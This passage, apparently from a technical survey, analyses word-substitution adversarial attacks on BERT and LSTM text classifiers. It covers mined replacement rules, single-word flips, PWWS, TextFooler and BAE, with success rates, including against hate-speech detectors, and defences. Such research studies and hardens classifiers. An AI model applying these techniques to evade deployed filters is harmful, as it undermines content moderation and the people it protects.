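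where the sum runs over all the wrong labels z. This is the drop in the true label's score plus the total rise in the scores of the others. The average over all trials with the same y, w and v is what they call the salience of the rule "in texts with label y, replace w by v".

Suppose a swap lowers the true label's score by 0.8 and raises the only other label's score by 0.5 in one text. In a second text, it raises the true label's score by 0.3 and lowers the other label's score by 0.2. The contributions are 1.3 and −0.5, which average to a salience of 0.4, so the rule stays in the table even though it favors the true label in one of the two texts.

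With more than two labels, the sum can rank a less effective swap higher, because an attack needs only one wrong label to overtake the true one. If the true label's score doesn't change, a swap that raises one wrong label's score by 2 and lowers two others by 0.5 each adds 1 to the sum. A swap that raises all three by 0.5 adds 1.5 and ranks higher, although it brings no wrong label as close to overtaking the true one.

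The scores come from an ensemble that averages six classifiers owned by the attacker. Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to pick the six from the 63 classifiers in their transfer tests. The 63 differ in architecture, input units, embeddings and depth, and the algorithm favoured those whose altered texts most often fooled the others. To attack a new text, the method applies the matching rule with the highest salience, then the next, until it reaches a limit on the share of words changed. It needs the text's true label but never queries the victim, so it can't detect success and may keep changing words after the victim's predicted label has flipped.

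The experiments used news articles on four topics (the AG News collection) and short film reviews, and allowed attacks to change at most 30 percent of the words. All the attacks chose synonyms from WordNet, a machine-readable thesaurus, with the same part of speech as the original word. The table compares the mined rules with rules built only from word counts, with the query-based attack PWWS, and with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

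| Texts and victims | Mined rules | Word–label statistics | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, all 63 classifiers | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| News, LSTM | 75.9% | 45.1% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| News, convolutional | 75.1% | 39.7% | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| Film reviews, all 63 classifiers | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
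| Film reviews, convolutional | 89.1% | 84.3% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

Neither set of rules used any queries to the classifier. Over all 63 classifiers, PWWS averaged about 176 queries per news text and 98 per film review, while the genetic attack averaged about 381 and 131. The mined rules did as well as PWWS on news overall and better against LSTMs, even though PWWS had access to the classifier's output after each swap.

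The rules fell much further behind the genetic attack against BERT than against LSTMs. The gap for LSTMs was 4.8 points on news and 2.1 on film reviews, while for BERT it was 32.5 and 34.5. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread importance over more of a text's words than the other classifiers do, which makes their predictions harder to change by replacing a few words. In their transfer tests on news, texts altered to fool one LSTM fooled a different LSTM 44.8 percent of the time, but BERT models only 19.0 percent of the time.

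The six classifiers in the ensemble are among the 63 victims, so the overall figures include some classifiers that helped to produce the rules. Yuan and colleagues repeated the procedure for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested the rules on three models that had not helped to produce them. The rules succeeded on 72.4, 73.8 and 68.4 percent of examples, and TextFooler on 72.9, 75.8 and 67.7 percent with about 24 queries per example. The third model, XLNet, is a large pre-trained transformer like BERT, so pre-training doesn't always protect a classifier from fixed rules, despite their weak result against BERT on news.

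Some altered news items fooled all 63 classifiers. In one, the rules turned "Nortel Networks Corp." into "Nortel Web Corp." and "senior executives" into "senior administrators". The first change gets the company's name wrong, and another rule produced a similar error, "Chairman Bush".

### What word counts reveal about the training data

The word–label statistics in the table require only labelled training texts, not a classifier. Yuan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly a word is associated with a label. This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. To rank replacements, they use these associations instead of the classifier's scores in the salience formula. A good replacement is then less strongly associated with the true label than the original word is, and more strongly associated with the other labels.

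In the film reviews, "toilet" has an association of 6.478 with negative reviews and 0 with positive ones, while for "bathroom" the values are reversed. In the paper's formula, 0 means the word and label never occur together. Mentioning a bathroom isn't praise, so this is an accident of the training set, but a classifier that has learned it can treat "bathroom" as evidence that a review is positive. The association with negative reviews is 4.620 for "excellent" and 0 for "splendid". Critics presumably use "excellent" in negative reviews when they list a bad film's few merits. Replacing it with "splendid" in such a review removes a word that occurs in negative training reviews.

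Yuan and colleagues take these differences between synonyms as evidence of bias in the data. That is convincing for "toilet" and "bathroom", but less so for another of their rules, which replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews. "Mediocre" is a harsher word, so a classifier that treats it as more negative has learned something correct about English. A difference in association can therefore come from a flawed training set or a poor synonym list, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

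Counts alone did nearly as well as the mined rules on film reviews (79.0 percent against 87.7 percent) but much worse on news (39.6 percent against 69.0 percent). Yuan and colleagues attribute the rules' advantage to the classifiers' scores, which reflect how the networks behave and the contexts of the swaps. Averaging keeps some of that information, since a replacement that works in most of a word's usual contexts gets a high salience, whereas counts of words and labels contain nothing about the rest of the sentence.

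### Fixing the new word and leaving the old one open

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) fix the inserted word but not the word it replaces. They look for words that flip a classifier's label regardless of where they are inserted or which word they replace. They got the idea from existing attacks, where the same word often appeared in many of the successful texts. For example, a classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology news when "online" was inserted.

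They define a word's flip capability, κ(w), as the share of correctly classified training texts whose label changes when w replaces one of the words, at whichever position works. A classifier's robustness to such changes, ρ, is the share of all text–word pairs for which no position works. The two are directly related:

ρ = 1 − (average of κ over the vocabulary).

Xu and colleagues computed a BERT classifier's exact robustness to single-word substitutions by trying every word at every position, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for film reviews. Robustness was 90.9 percent for the news texts and 83.8 percent for the reviews, so an average word could flip the classification of about 9 percent of the news texts and 16 percent of the reviews. The top 0.1 percent of words could flip as much as 38.7 percent of the news texts and 49.4 percent of the reviews.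 These figures include substitutions that change a text's meaning or break its grammar.

For news, seven of the ten words that can change the label of the most texts concern technology, and "Linux" alone can change the label of 49 percent of the texts. Xu and colleagues argue that replacing one word in a sports report with "Linux" doesn't make it a technology report. For film reviews, most of the top ten are negative words such as "never". Some of those swaps may reverse the opinion in a review, in which case the classifier is right to change its label.

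Trying every swap is too slow for routine use, so the paper also introduces a faster way to estimate κ. The method masks one position at a time, computes the gradient there, and uses a first-order estimate to rank every word that could fill the position. It then runs the classifier on the most promising swaps and stops after a set number of failures in a row. In a second pass, it tries words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label. The estimated κ is a lower bound because the method counts only swaps it has confirmed with the classifier and can miss others that would succeed.

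The attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and considers substituting each one at every position in the text. It runs the victim classifier on a sample of the resulting texts until it has found 50 that flip the label or has none left to try. It keeps the label-flipping text with the best combination of fluency and similarity to the original. Every word in every text therefore has the same 50 candidate replacements, but which one the attack uses, and where, still depends on the text.

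The next table gives success rates against BERT. TextFooler, BAE and CLARE all replace several words if they need to. CLARE takes its suggestions from a masked language model and can also insert words. For every attack, Xu and colleagues counted only altered texts that a sentence-comparison model scored above 0.8 for similarity to the original.

| Texts | TextFooler | BAE | CLARE | Single-word attack |
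|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.2% | 19.3% | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| Film reviews | 72.4% | 41.3% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 63.6% | 42.8% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Hate speech | 57.2% | 37.9% | 83.6% | 92.1% |

The single-word attack, which uses one word from a list of 50, outperformed TextFooler and BAE on all four datasets and CLARE on two. Part of its advantage may come from the scoring, because it selects for the same kind of sentence similarity that decides whether an attack counts as successful.

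Many of the other attacks' successes also changed only one word. On film reviews, the share was 49.2 percent for TextFooler, 66.6 percent for BAE and 66.2 percent for CLARE. On news, it was lower, at 17.0, 35.8 and 38.6 percent respectively. When Xu and colleagues counted only single-word successes, TextFooler's success rate on news fell from 65.2 to 11.1 percent, because a single near-synonym rarely changes the classifier's prediction as "Linux" does.

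Human raters agreed that the original label still applied to 87 percent of the altered news texts and 93 percent of the altered film reviews, compared with 80 and 69 percent for TextFooler and 82 and 83 percent for CLARE. They rated only 100 texts from each collection, all chosen from those on which all three attacks succeeded. The changes might have been harder to accept in texts where any of the attacks failed.

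Computing the word list takes many queries. On film reviews, estimating κ took 12,242 queries per training text, or about 12 million for a sample of 1,000 texts. Each attack then took about 470 queries, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. With this difference of 990 queries per text, an attacker would have to alter more than 12,000 texts before using fewer queries in total than with CLARE. The estimate also requires gradients, so Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it to others, who could use it with only query access.

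BERT dates from 2018. Xu and colleagues also attacked DistilBERT and RoBERTa, both from 2019, with success rates between 68.1 and 94.2 percent. They left large language models to future work. Yuan and colleagues attacked classifiers that are no newer, so these success rates may not hold for classifiers built on models from 2025 and 2026.

To defend a classifier, Xu and colleagues continue its training on texts with one altered word. Half of each training batch contains the swaps predicted from the gradient to do the most harm. The other half mixes original texts, random swaps, and swaps that insert a word much more common under another label, such as "Linux" in business news. This last kind of swap works even with words missing from the classifier's vocabulary.

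For BERT, this training cut the single-word attack's success rate from 82.7 to 33.7 percent on news and from 93.5 to 61.8 percent on film reviews. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts changed by at most 1.3 points on any of the four collections. Protection varied by model, and DistilBERT gained none on film reviews, where the attack's success rate went from 73.2 to 73.4 percent.

The training also helped much less against attacks that can change several words. On news, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell only from 65.2 to 60.9 percent, and CLARE's from 84.4 to 81.4 percent. CLARE's single-word successes fell from 32.6 to 19.0 percent, so the training blocked many one-word changes, but CLARE could usually still make BERT misclassify the text by changing more words.

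## When is one fixed replacement per word enough, and when does it fail?

The rules mined by Yuan and colleagues did as well overall as a query-based attack on news articles, but much worse than a genetic attack against BERT. Whether a fixed replacement can work as well as one chosen for each text depends on how the victim classifier combines words. If the same candidate is best in every text, the attacker can use it everywhere without making the attack weaker.

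### Classifiers that add up words

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives each word w a weight c(w) and computes the score

S(x) = b + c(w₁) + … + c(wₙ),

where b is a constant. It labels the text positive if the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. Naive Bayes and logistic regression on word counts, two older methods of text classification, both have this form.

Replacing w with v at one position changes the score by c(v) − c(w), regardless of the other words in the text. To turn a positive text negative, the attacker chooses the candidate with the lowest weight, v\*. If "decent" has a weight of 1 and its candidates are "passable" at −1 and "superb" at 3, then "passable" is the best choice in every positive text. In negative texts the attacker wants to raise the score, so "superb" is the best choice. The attacker needs two replacement tables, one for each label.

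The same holds when an attack changes several words. If any choice of replacements from the fixed candidate lists gets a positive text labelled negative, the table's replacements do too. Swapping the attack's choices one by one for v\*, the table's replacement for the original word, lowers the score or leaves it the same at each step, so the final text is still labelled negative. The swaps also don't change any additional positions.

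The attacker doesn't need a search to find the smallest number of changes either. Each swap lowers the score by c(w) − c(v\*), so the attacker can make the swaps with the largest reductions first and stop when the score reaches 0.

This proof requires only that v\* is the best candidate whatever the rest of the text contains, so word effects don't have to be strictly additive. If an exclamation mark doubled the effect of every word in its sentence, "passable" would still lower the score more than "superb" would, and the table would still be optimal.

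The proof works only if each word's list of candidate replacements depends on that word alone. An attack that also checks whether each altered sentence is fluent may reject v\* in some texts and allow it in others. The best permitted replacement then varies from text to text, even if the classifier only adds up weights.

With three or more labels, one replacement table for each true label may not be enough. Suppose "results" appears in two sports articles. Replacing it with "earnings" raises the business score by 2, and replacing it with "outputs" raises the technology score by 2, with no other effects. In the first article, sports leads business by 1 point and technology by 5. In the second, it leads technology by 1 and business by 5. Only "earnings" changes the first article's label, and only "outputs" changes the second's. With an additive classifier, each word still has one best replacement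 for each pair of true and target labels, but the attacker has to choose a target label for each text.

### A word whose effect reverses

With a two-label classifier, texts with the same label can also require different replacements for a word if the surrounding words change the direction of its effect. Suppose "decent", "passable" and "superb" have the values 1, −1 and 3. Text A, "A decent thriller", scores 0.5 plus the word's value. Text B, "The original was decent, but this remake is better", scores 2.5 minus the word's value, because the classifier counts praise for the original against the remake. Both texts start at 1.5 and are classified as positive.

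| Word used | Score of text A | Score of text B |
|---|---|---|
| decent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| passable | **−0.5** | 3.5 |
| superb | 3.5 | **−0.5** |

"Passable" flips only A and "superb" flips only B, so no fixed replacement flips both. An attacker who chooses separately for each text flips both with one swap in each. (A strict synonym list would exclude "superb", but the arithmetic is the same for any three words with these values.)

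An attacker who used the gradient would make the right choice in both texts. The score rises with the word's value in A and falls with it in B, so the gradient has opposite signs in the two texts. The first-order estimate is exact here because the score changes linearly with the value.

Neither swap changes the score on average. "Passable" lowers it by 2 in A and raises it by 2 in B, and "superb" does the reverse. Ranking rules by their average effect, as Yuan and colleagues do, would therefore make both swaps look useless. An attacker who counted flips would see that each swap works in half of the texts.

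The size of the loss depends on how common such reversals are. If a share p of positive texts behave like A and the rest like B, the average change from "passable" is

−2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p.

With p = 0.9, this is −1.6. Averaging would then select "passable", which flips 90 percent of the texts and makes the classifier more confident in the other 10 percent. Choosing a replacement for each text flips all of them. The example shows that a fixed replacement can fail, but not how often this happens in practice.

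The attacker also has options that take less work than a full search. A conditional rule, such as "replace 'decent' with 'superb' after 'the original was'", handles text B. With query access, the attacker could try both words.

A fixed replacement table loses little when interactions between words are small. Let a(v) be the average change in score from replacing the word w with v, and suppose the change in any particular text, including partly altered ones, is within δ of a(v). The attacker puts the candidate with the lowest average into the table. In a given text, the change from this candidate is at most δ above its average, and the change from any rival is at most δ below its own. The table's choice is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best choice at that position, and over k changed positions the total shortfall is at most 2kδ.

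For example, with δ = 0.1 and three changes, the shortfall is at most 0.6. If free choice could lower a positive text's score to −0.7, replacements from the table would bring it to −0.1 or lower, which still flips the label. In the "decent" example, δ is 2, so the shortfall from one swap can be as large as 4. It reaches that limit in text B, where "passable" gives a score of 3.5 and "superb" would have given −0.5.

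### How many texts a table can reach

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines an attack's perturbation space as all the texts it can make from one original by either keeping the word at each changeable position or replacing it with one of that position's candidates. With 20 positions and 8 candidates for each, there are nine options per position, so the space contains 9²⁰ texts, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. With one fixed replacement per word, there are only two options per position, so the space contains at most 2²⁰ texts, or about one million.

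Limiting the number of changes makes both sets much smaller. If the attack may change at most four of the twenty words, the fixed table can produce 6,196 texts, counting the original, and free choice can produce about 20.4 million.

A larger set of texts doesn't always contain a stronger attack. Against an additive classifier, the most damaging of the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ texts is also among the million that the fixed table can reach, and the attacker can find it directly from the weights. But in the "decent" example, where the table allows two versions of each text and free choice allows three, the attack succeeds on both texts only when the third version is available.

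If an attacker targets a single text with no repeated words, any successful set of replacements can be written afterwards as a table with one fixed replacement per word. The table restricts the attacker only when a word appears again, later in the same text or in another one.

### Repeated words in one text

Suppose the opening sentence of a film review uses "terrible" three times. If the attacker can keep each occurrence or replace it with one of four candidates, the sentence has 125 possible versions. With one fixed replacement, it has eight, because the attacker can still choose which occurrences to change. If the attacker must replace all occurrences or none, it has only two.

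Using the same replacement throughout is optimal against a classifier that counts words and adds up their weights, but it may not be against one that records only whether each word is present. Suppose a quirk of the training data gives "horrific" a weight of 0.5 and "horrifying" a weight of 0.4, and the attacker wants to raise the score of a negative review. If the classifier counts words, three uses of "horrific" add 1.5, while two of "horrific" and one of "horrifying" add 1.4. If it only checks for presence, repeating "horrific" adds 0.5 and the mixture adds 0.9. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues produced this same mixture, although that doesn't prove their classifier worked this way.

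A repeated word could also need two replacements if a text uses it in two senses, but this seems to be rare. In *One Sense Per Discourse*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) tested nine ambiguous nouns, including "drum", "hull" and "campaign". They showed five judges pairs of sentences from an encyclopedia and asked whether the noun had the same sense in both. The majority found the same sense in 51 of the 54 pairs taken from the same article, or 94 percent. In a more varied collection of American texts, one of the researchers found the same sense in 102 of 106 pairs.

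These are small samples of a few nouns, and the second had only one judge. Still, they suggest that if an attacker reads a text and then picks one replacement per word, the replacement would rarely fit the word's sense in one place but not in another. A replacement from a table written in advance may fit one text but not the next, because the same noun may have a different sense there.

### Word senses and word forms

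In the encyclopedia that Gale and colleagues studied, "crane" is a machine in some articles and a bird in others. They labelled every occurrence of 97 words and found that 67 had only one sense. The other 30 were more frequent and made up about 47 percent of the occurrences.

Some senses of an ambiguous word are usually much more common than others. For words with two senses, the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the sense is, was 0.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A word with this entropy has its more common sense in about 86 percent of its uses. A fixed replacement that suits this sense would therefore have the right meaning in most texts, at least in an encyclopedia.

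A replacement can have the right sense and still sound wrong in a sentence. Linguists study this as lexical substitution, the task of finding a replacement that suits a word's context. McCarthy and Navigli (2007), in *SemEval-2007 Task 10*, compared ten systems from eight teams on 201 words with several meanings, with ten sentences per word. Five native speakers had suggested replacements for each sentence.

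For comparison, they also tested a fixed replacement, normally the most frequent synonym from the first sense that the thesaurus WordNet lists for the word, whatever the sentence. Where the annotators had a single favourite answer, the fixed replacement matched it 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the best system. With ten guesses each, WordNet's synonyms included the favourite 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.3 percent for the best system. Using the sentence helped, but the advantage was modest for a single guess, and the systems date from 2007.

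A good synonym might match none of the annotators' answers in that test, because their own suggestions overlapped by only 27.75 percent on average. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by showing people candidate replacements and asking whether they would consider using each one if they were writing the sentence. Most of the candidates came from a thesaurus that ignores context.

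Each word had 60.7 candidates on average, of which a majority of the judges approved only 4.1. For "amazing" in "I read an amazing paper today", a thesaurus offers "fascinating" but also "prodigious". The share of candidates an attacker could use is probably higher, because an attacker can accept many words that a careful author would not. The judges were strict even with human suggestions, rejecting 75.7 percent of the replacements that annotators in an earlier project had proposed for the same sentences.

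The thesaurus's fixed candidate list also missed some good replacements. Of the acceptable ones, 21.5 percent came only from the earlier annotators. Lee and colleagues give "thought-provoking" as an example of a word that can replace "amazing" in the right context but that a thesaurus might not list.

Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, argue that a good replacement has to fit the sentence but need not be a synonym. They asked 21 colleagues to choose between single-word replacements from human annotators and from two language-model methods. When the original word was shown, respondents chose the researchers' own method in 62 percent of answers and the annotators' words in 25 percent. When it was hidden, the figures were 38 and 41 percent. Someone reading an attacked text also sees only the new word, so whether it fits the sentence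 may affect detection more than how close it is to the original. A replacement that fits can still change the text's meaning. The survey didn't include a fixed thesaurus entry, so we don't know from it how much worse one would have done.

Fixed replacements can also have the wrong grammatical form. Lee and colleagues note that the standard tests of lexical substitution list only dictionary forms, such as "run" where the sentence needs "ran". An attacker can add separate entries for "run" and "ran", but this doesn't work when two tenses share a form. "Cut" is present tense in "they cut prices every spring" and past tense in "they cut prices last spring", so the first needs "lower" and the second "lowered". Recording the part of speech in the table doesn't help, since "cut" is a verb in both. A replacement can also make the previous word wrong, as when "acceptable" replaces "decent" and produces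 "a acceptable film".

### How much do real classifiers depend on single words?

The "decent" example matters little if real classifiers respond to a few keywords in much the same way in every context, because δ is then small and a fixed table does almost as well as free choice. The success of mined rules against LSTMs is consistent with this, and several studies have measured how much classifiers depend on keywords.

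In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of sentences that three BERT-type classifiers had labelled correctly. The classifiers still identified the sentiment of film-review sentences correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy at judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell to 50.7 percent, as expected if a classifier uses word order.

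The researchers then used LIME, a method that hides words at random to estimate how much each contributes to the prediction. When the most important word in a review sentence was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4 percent of the time. They estimate from this that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60 percent of the sentences. But only about 57 percent of the most important words were in their dictionary of positive and negative words, so they seem to assume that the rest predict the label equally well. They also selected sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, which favours sentences with strong keywords.

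Pham and colleagues also found that a word's importance barely changed when they shuffled the words around it, except when the task was judging grammar or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This doesn't show that a classifier is close to additive, because shuffling a sentence keeps all its words. A classifier could reverse the effect of "decent" whenever "original" appears anywhere in the text, and it would give the same answer for every word order. An attack on it would still need different replacements for texts A and B. LIME could miss such a reversal too, because it averages a word's effect over many versions of the text with some words hidden.

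Another of their experiments shows that words can still interact after they are shuffled. The task was to decide whether a passage answers a question. The classifiers kept 89 percent of their correct predictions when the question's words were shuffled, so they depended little on word order. Yet one classifier, based on RoBERTa, relied heavily on matching words between the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed". Pham and colleagues traced this matching to 15 attention heads, which are components that link words to one another. Switching them off cut accuracy from 100 to 75.5 percent on examples the classifier had answered correctly, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97 percent.

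In a task like this, the effect of a replacement depends on the other text. An attacker who wants to break a match can often use the same rare synonym every time, since it is unlikely to appear in the passage. To create a false match, the attacker needs a word that does appear there, and that word varies by passage.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) gives another reason to distinguish whether a classifier needs word order from whether it simply adds up a separate contribution from each word. Its method took an unordered collection of words, searched for a plausible order, and gave the result to BERT. BERT then reached at least 94 percent of its usual accuracy on the sentiment task, so the words alone contain most of the information needed. But BERT could still combine the words in complicated ways once they were back in order, and the same kind of classifier did substantially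 worse on randomly ordered text.

These results also depend on the task. Most come from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that a variety of tasks outside GLUE do require word order.

The single-word attack is more direct evidence that keywords matter, because it measures changes in the label. Xu and colleagues found that 95 percent of the words in BERT's vocabulary could each flip the label of at least 6.5 percent of news texts and 12.4 percent of film reviews. However, the new word could replace any word in the text, so "Linux" may flip one article's label by replacing "bank" and another's by replacing "shares". The finding shows that one inserted word can work in many texts, but not that "bank" has the same best replacement in all of them.

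Pal and Tople's single-word scores leave a similar gap. Adding them up usually gave the correct label for unaltered texts, but predicting how a swap changes the score is harder than predicting a label, because a label covers a range of scores. For example, any score from 1.5 to 3.5 means "positive".

A direct test would try each of a word's candidate replacements in many texts and record how often the best one changes. Yuan and colleagues' mining procedure already runs these trials but keeps only the average for each rule.

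## How do attacks fit the replacement to the sentence?

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaced "experienced" with different words in two Yelp reviews. It used "skilled" in "They need to hire experienced sales rep" and "encountered" in "You don't know what I've experienced here." Each replacement made a BERT classifier change its rating from one star to five. Swapping the two replacements would have made both sentences ungrammatical, so a table with one entry for "experienced" can't supply a suitable replacement for both.

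### Choosing from a thesaurus by querying the victim

The simplest way to take account of the sentence is to try each of a word's synonyms in it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that does this with synonyms from WordNet.

1. At each position, PWWS tries the synonyms one at a time and keeps the one that most lowers the victim's probability for the true label. Call this drop ΔP.
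2. It replaces the original word with a marker for an unknown word and measures how far the probability falls. This drop is the word's saliency, S.
3. It ranks the positions by ΔP · exp(S) and makes the chosen replacements in that order until the label changes.

Suppose the classifier gives the sales complaint a 0.90 probability of being negative. The list for "experienced" contains "skilled", "seasoned" and "encountered", which would lower that probability to 0.55, 0.80 and 0.40 respectively. PWWS picks "encountered" because it lowers the probability most, and produces "hire encountered sales rep". As in a gradient attack, the rest of the sentence affects the choice only through the classifier's output, which doesn't measure whether the sentence is grammatical.

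Saliency has a limited effect on the order. Every saliency is a drop from the same starting probability, so two saliencies differ by at most 1, and one value of exp(S) is at most e (about 2.7) times the other. If "mature" has a saliency of 0.40 and a best drop of 0.30, while "experienced" has 0.30 and 0.50, "experienced" still goes first, with a score of 0.67 against 0.45.

For names of people, places and organisations, PWWS also considers the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the true label. This candidate is the same for every name of that type in texts with that label, so it is a fixed replacement in an attack that otherwise chooses replacements per text. The swap turns a news report about one city into a report about another and adds evidence for a different label, although Ren and colleagues describe the change in meaning as slight.

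The table compares PWWS with four other ways of choosing from WordNet synonyms. It gives the victim model's accuracy after each attack, with the share of words changed in brackets.

| Choice of synonym and order | Film reviews, convolutional | Film reviews, LSTM | News, convolutional | Questions, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | 84.9% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Random synonym | 45.4% (22.0%) | 37.8% (17.8%) | 74.1% (22.2%) | 74.5% (40.9%) |
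| First-order estimate | 37.4% (20.5%) | 14.6% (12.6%) | 73.6% (22.1%) | 73.8% (41.1%) |
| Queries, in text order | 10.0% (15.1%) | 3.6% (4.3%) | 60.7% (20.3%) | 62.5% (37.1%) |
| Queries, most salient word first | 9.6% (14.4%) | 3.9% (4.7%) | 59.7% (20.2%) | 62.5% (39.8%) |
| PWWS | 5.5% (3.8%) | 2.0% (3.4%) | 56.7% (16.8%) | 53.0% (35.1%) |

Random synonyms lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on film reviews by 41 points, though the attack changed more than a fifth of the words. Choosing each synonym by querying the network lowered accuracy by another 35 points, with fewer changes. On news, choosing synonyms this way lowered accuracy by only about 13 points more than random choice did. The first-order estimate did hardly better than random choice on news and questions, which fits its known inaccuracy when word vectors are far apart.

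PWWS's ordering mainly reduces the number of words changed. Against the convolutional network on film reviews, PWWS altered 3.8 percent of the words, compared with 15.1 percent when the attack worked through the text from beginning to end. Some of PWWS's lead over the other methods on news may come from its extra replacement candidates for names, since the paper describes the other methods as using WordNet.

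### Checks on a fixed list

TextFooler finds replacements using counter-fitted word vectors instead of the thesaurus. Mrkšić and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2016, starting from ordinary word embeddings and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Their method moves the vectors to reduce three penalties, which apply when antonyms lie close together, when synonyms lie far apart, and when words move away from their original neighbours. The last penalty preserves the information in the original embeddings about words that appear in neither list.

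The resulting neighbour list still depends only on the word, so TextFooler checks part of speech and sentence similarity to fit the replacement to the sentence. In the sales complaint, "experienced" is an adjective, so the part-of-speech check should remove "encountered" and keep "skilled". In the other review, "experienced" is a verb, so the check should do the reverse.

Neither a part-of-speech check nor a sentence-similarity check reliably separates two senses of a word that share a part of speech. "Mature" can describe people or fruit, so a list of its neighbours might include "ripe", which passes the first check because it is also an adjective. Replacing "mature enough to handle questions" with "ripe enough to handle questions" is wrong, but only one word changes, so a sentence-comparison model may well rate the two as similar.

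Many words also have no usable neighbours. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) examined lists of up to eight counter-fitted neighbours within a set distance for each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary. At least 24,389 of the words, nearly half, had an empty list.

They also linked every word to its neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. One connected group of 19,122 words contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Counter-fitting keeps direct neighbours roughly synonymous, but a chain of neighbours can still lead from a word to its opposite. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues can follow such a chain because it builds each list of replacements from the current altered text and can replace the same position more than once. Jia and colleagues prevent this by taking every list from the original word and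 allowing only one replacement per position.

### A language model as a filter

A language model assigns a probability to a piece of text, so it can be used to test whether a candidate suits the words around it. Jia and colleagues keep candidate v for the word xᵢ only if

log P(xᵢ₋₆, …, xᵢ₋₁, v, xᵢ₊₁, …, xᵢ₊₆) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋₆, …, xᵢ₊₆) − δ,

with δ = 5. The window contains the word and six words on either side. With natural logarithms, a swap may make the window up to e⁵, or about 148, times less probable.

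For "mature" in the sales complaint, the window runs from "hire" to the end of the sentence. Suppose its log probability is −60 and falls to −63 with "responsible" and −67 with "ripe". The limit is −65, so the filter keeps "responsible" and removes "ripe". The width of the window matters here because a window with only one word on each side would be "are mature enough", which could describe pears as well as sales staff. According to Jia and colleagues, Alzantot and colleagues had to use a window that narrow because their language model was slower.

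The condition is easier to interpret after splitting the window's probability into one factor per word, each given the words before it. The factors before position i are the same on both sides and cancel. The change in log probability is then

[log P(v | words before) − log P(xᵢ | words before)] + the change for the six words after it.

The first bracket penalises rare words, whatever they mean. If "seasoned" is 50 times less likely than "experienced" after "They need to hire", the substitution uses up 3.9 of the allowed 5 before the model scores the next word. A common word with the wrong meaning gets only a small penalty. For example, "good" and "bad" are both likely in most places where either appears. The filter therefore relies on the neighbour list to exclude changes of meaning.

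It also allows some very poor English. In one enthusiastic film review from Jia and colleagues' experiments, the attack changed 16 of 57 words. "Beautiful movie" became "handsome movie", "can't wait till" became "couldn't wait unless", and one passage became "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it".

There are two likely reasons. First, the filter compares a swap with the original, however improbable the original is, and the last passage already contained a typing error ("how the did it"). Second, the filter tests each swap with all the other words unchanged, but the attack then combines the swaps. If their effects add up, 16 permitted swaps can lower the log probability of a text by 80.

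### Candidates written for the sentence

The methods so far can only filter a list of replacement words compiled without reference to the sentence. A masked language model can instead use the surrounding text to propose candidates for each position. Three well-known attacks work this way.

BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan published in 2020, hides the word it wants to replace.

1. It deletes each word in turn to find out which ones matter most to the victim.
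2. It puts a blank in place of an important word and asks BERT for the most probable fillers.
3. It removes fillers with the wrong part of speech and those that lower the sentence similarity too far.
4. It tries the rest on the victim. If any filler flips the label, it uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise it makes the most damaging swap and moves on to the next word.

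For "They need to hire … sales rep", the words that fill the gap might be "new", "more", "good" and "skilled". All four fit the sentence, but only "skilled" roughly keeps the reviewer's meaning. BAE can also insert a word next to an existing one.

BERT-Attack, also from 2020, leaves the original word visible when it generates candidates. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) summarise the rest of the procedure in *Fact-Saboteurs*. The attack hides each word in turn to measure its importance, then gets candidates for the important words, in order, from an ordinary pre-trained BERT. It discards candidates below a probability threshold, limits the number of words it may change, and uses the victim model's output to pick the most damaging candidate. It doesn't need a part-of-speech check, on the reasoning that BERT already takes the sentence into account.

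When the word is hidden, the model computes P(v | the other words), which doesn't depend on the original word. Two otherwise identical reviews, one asking for "experienced" sales staff and the other for "inexperienced" sales staff, would therefore get the same suggestions with the same probabilities. If the word is left visible, the two reviews generally get different suggestions, which tend to be closer to the original word. BERT can make predictions at a visible position because, during training, it sometimes had to predict a word that had been left in place.

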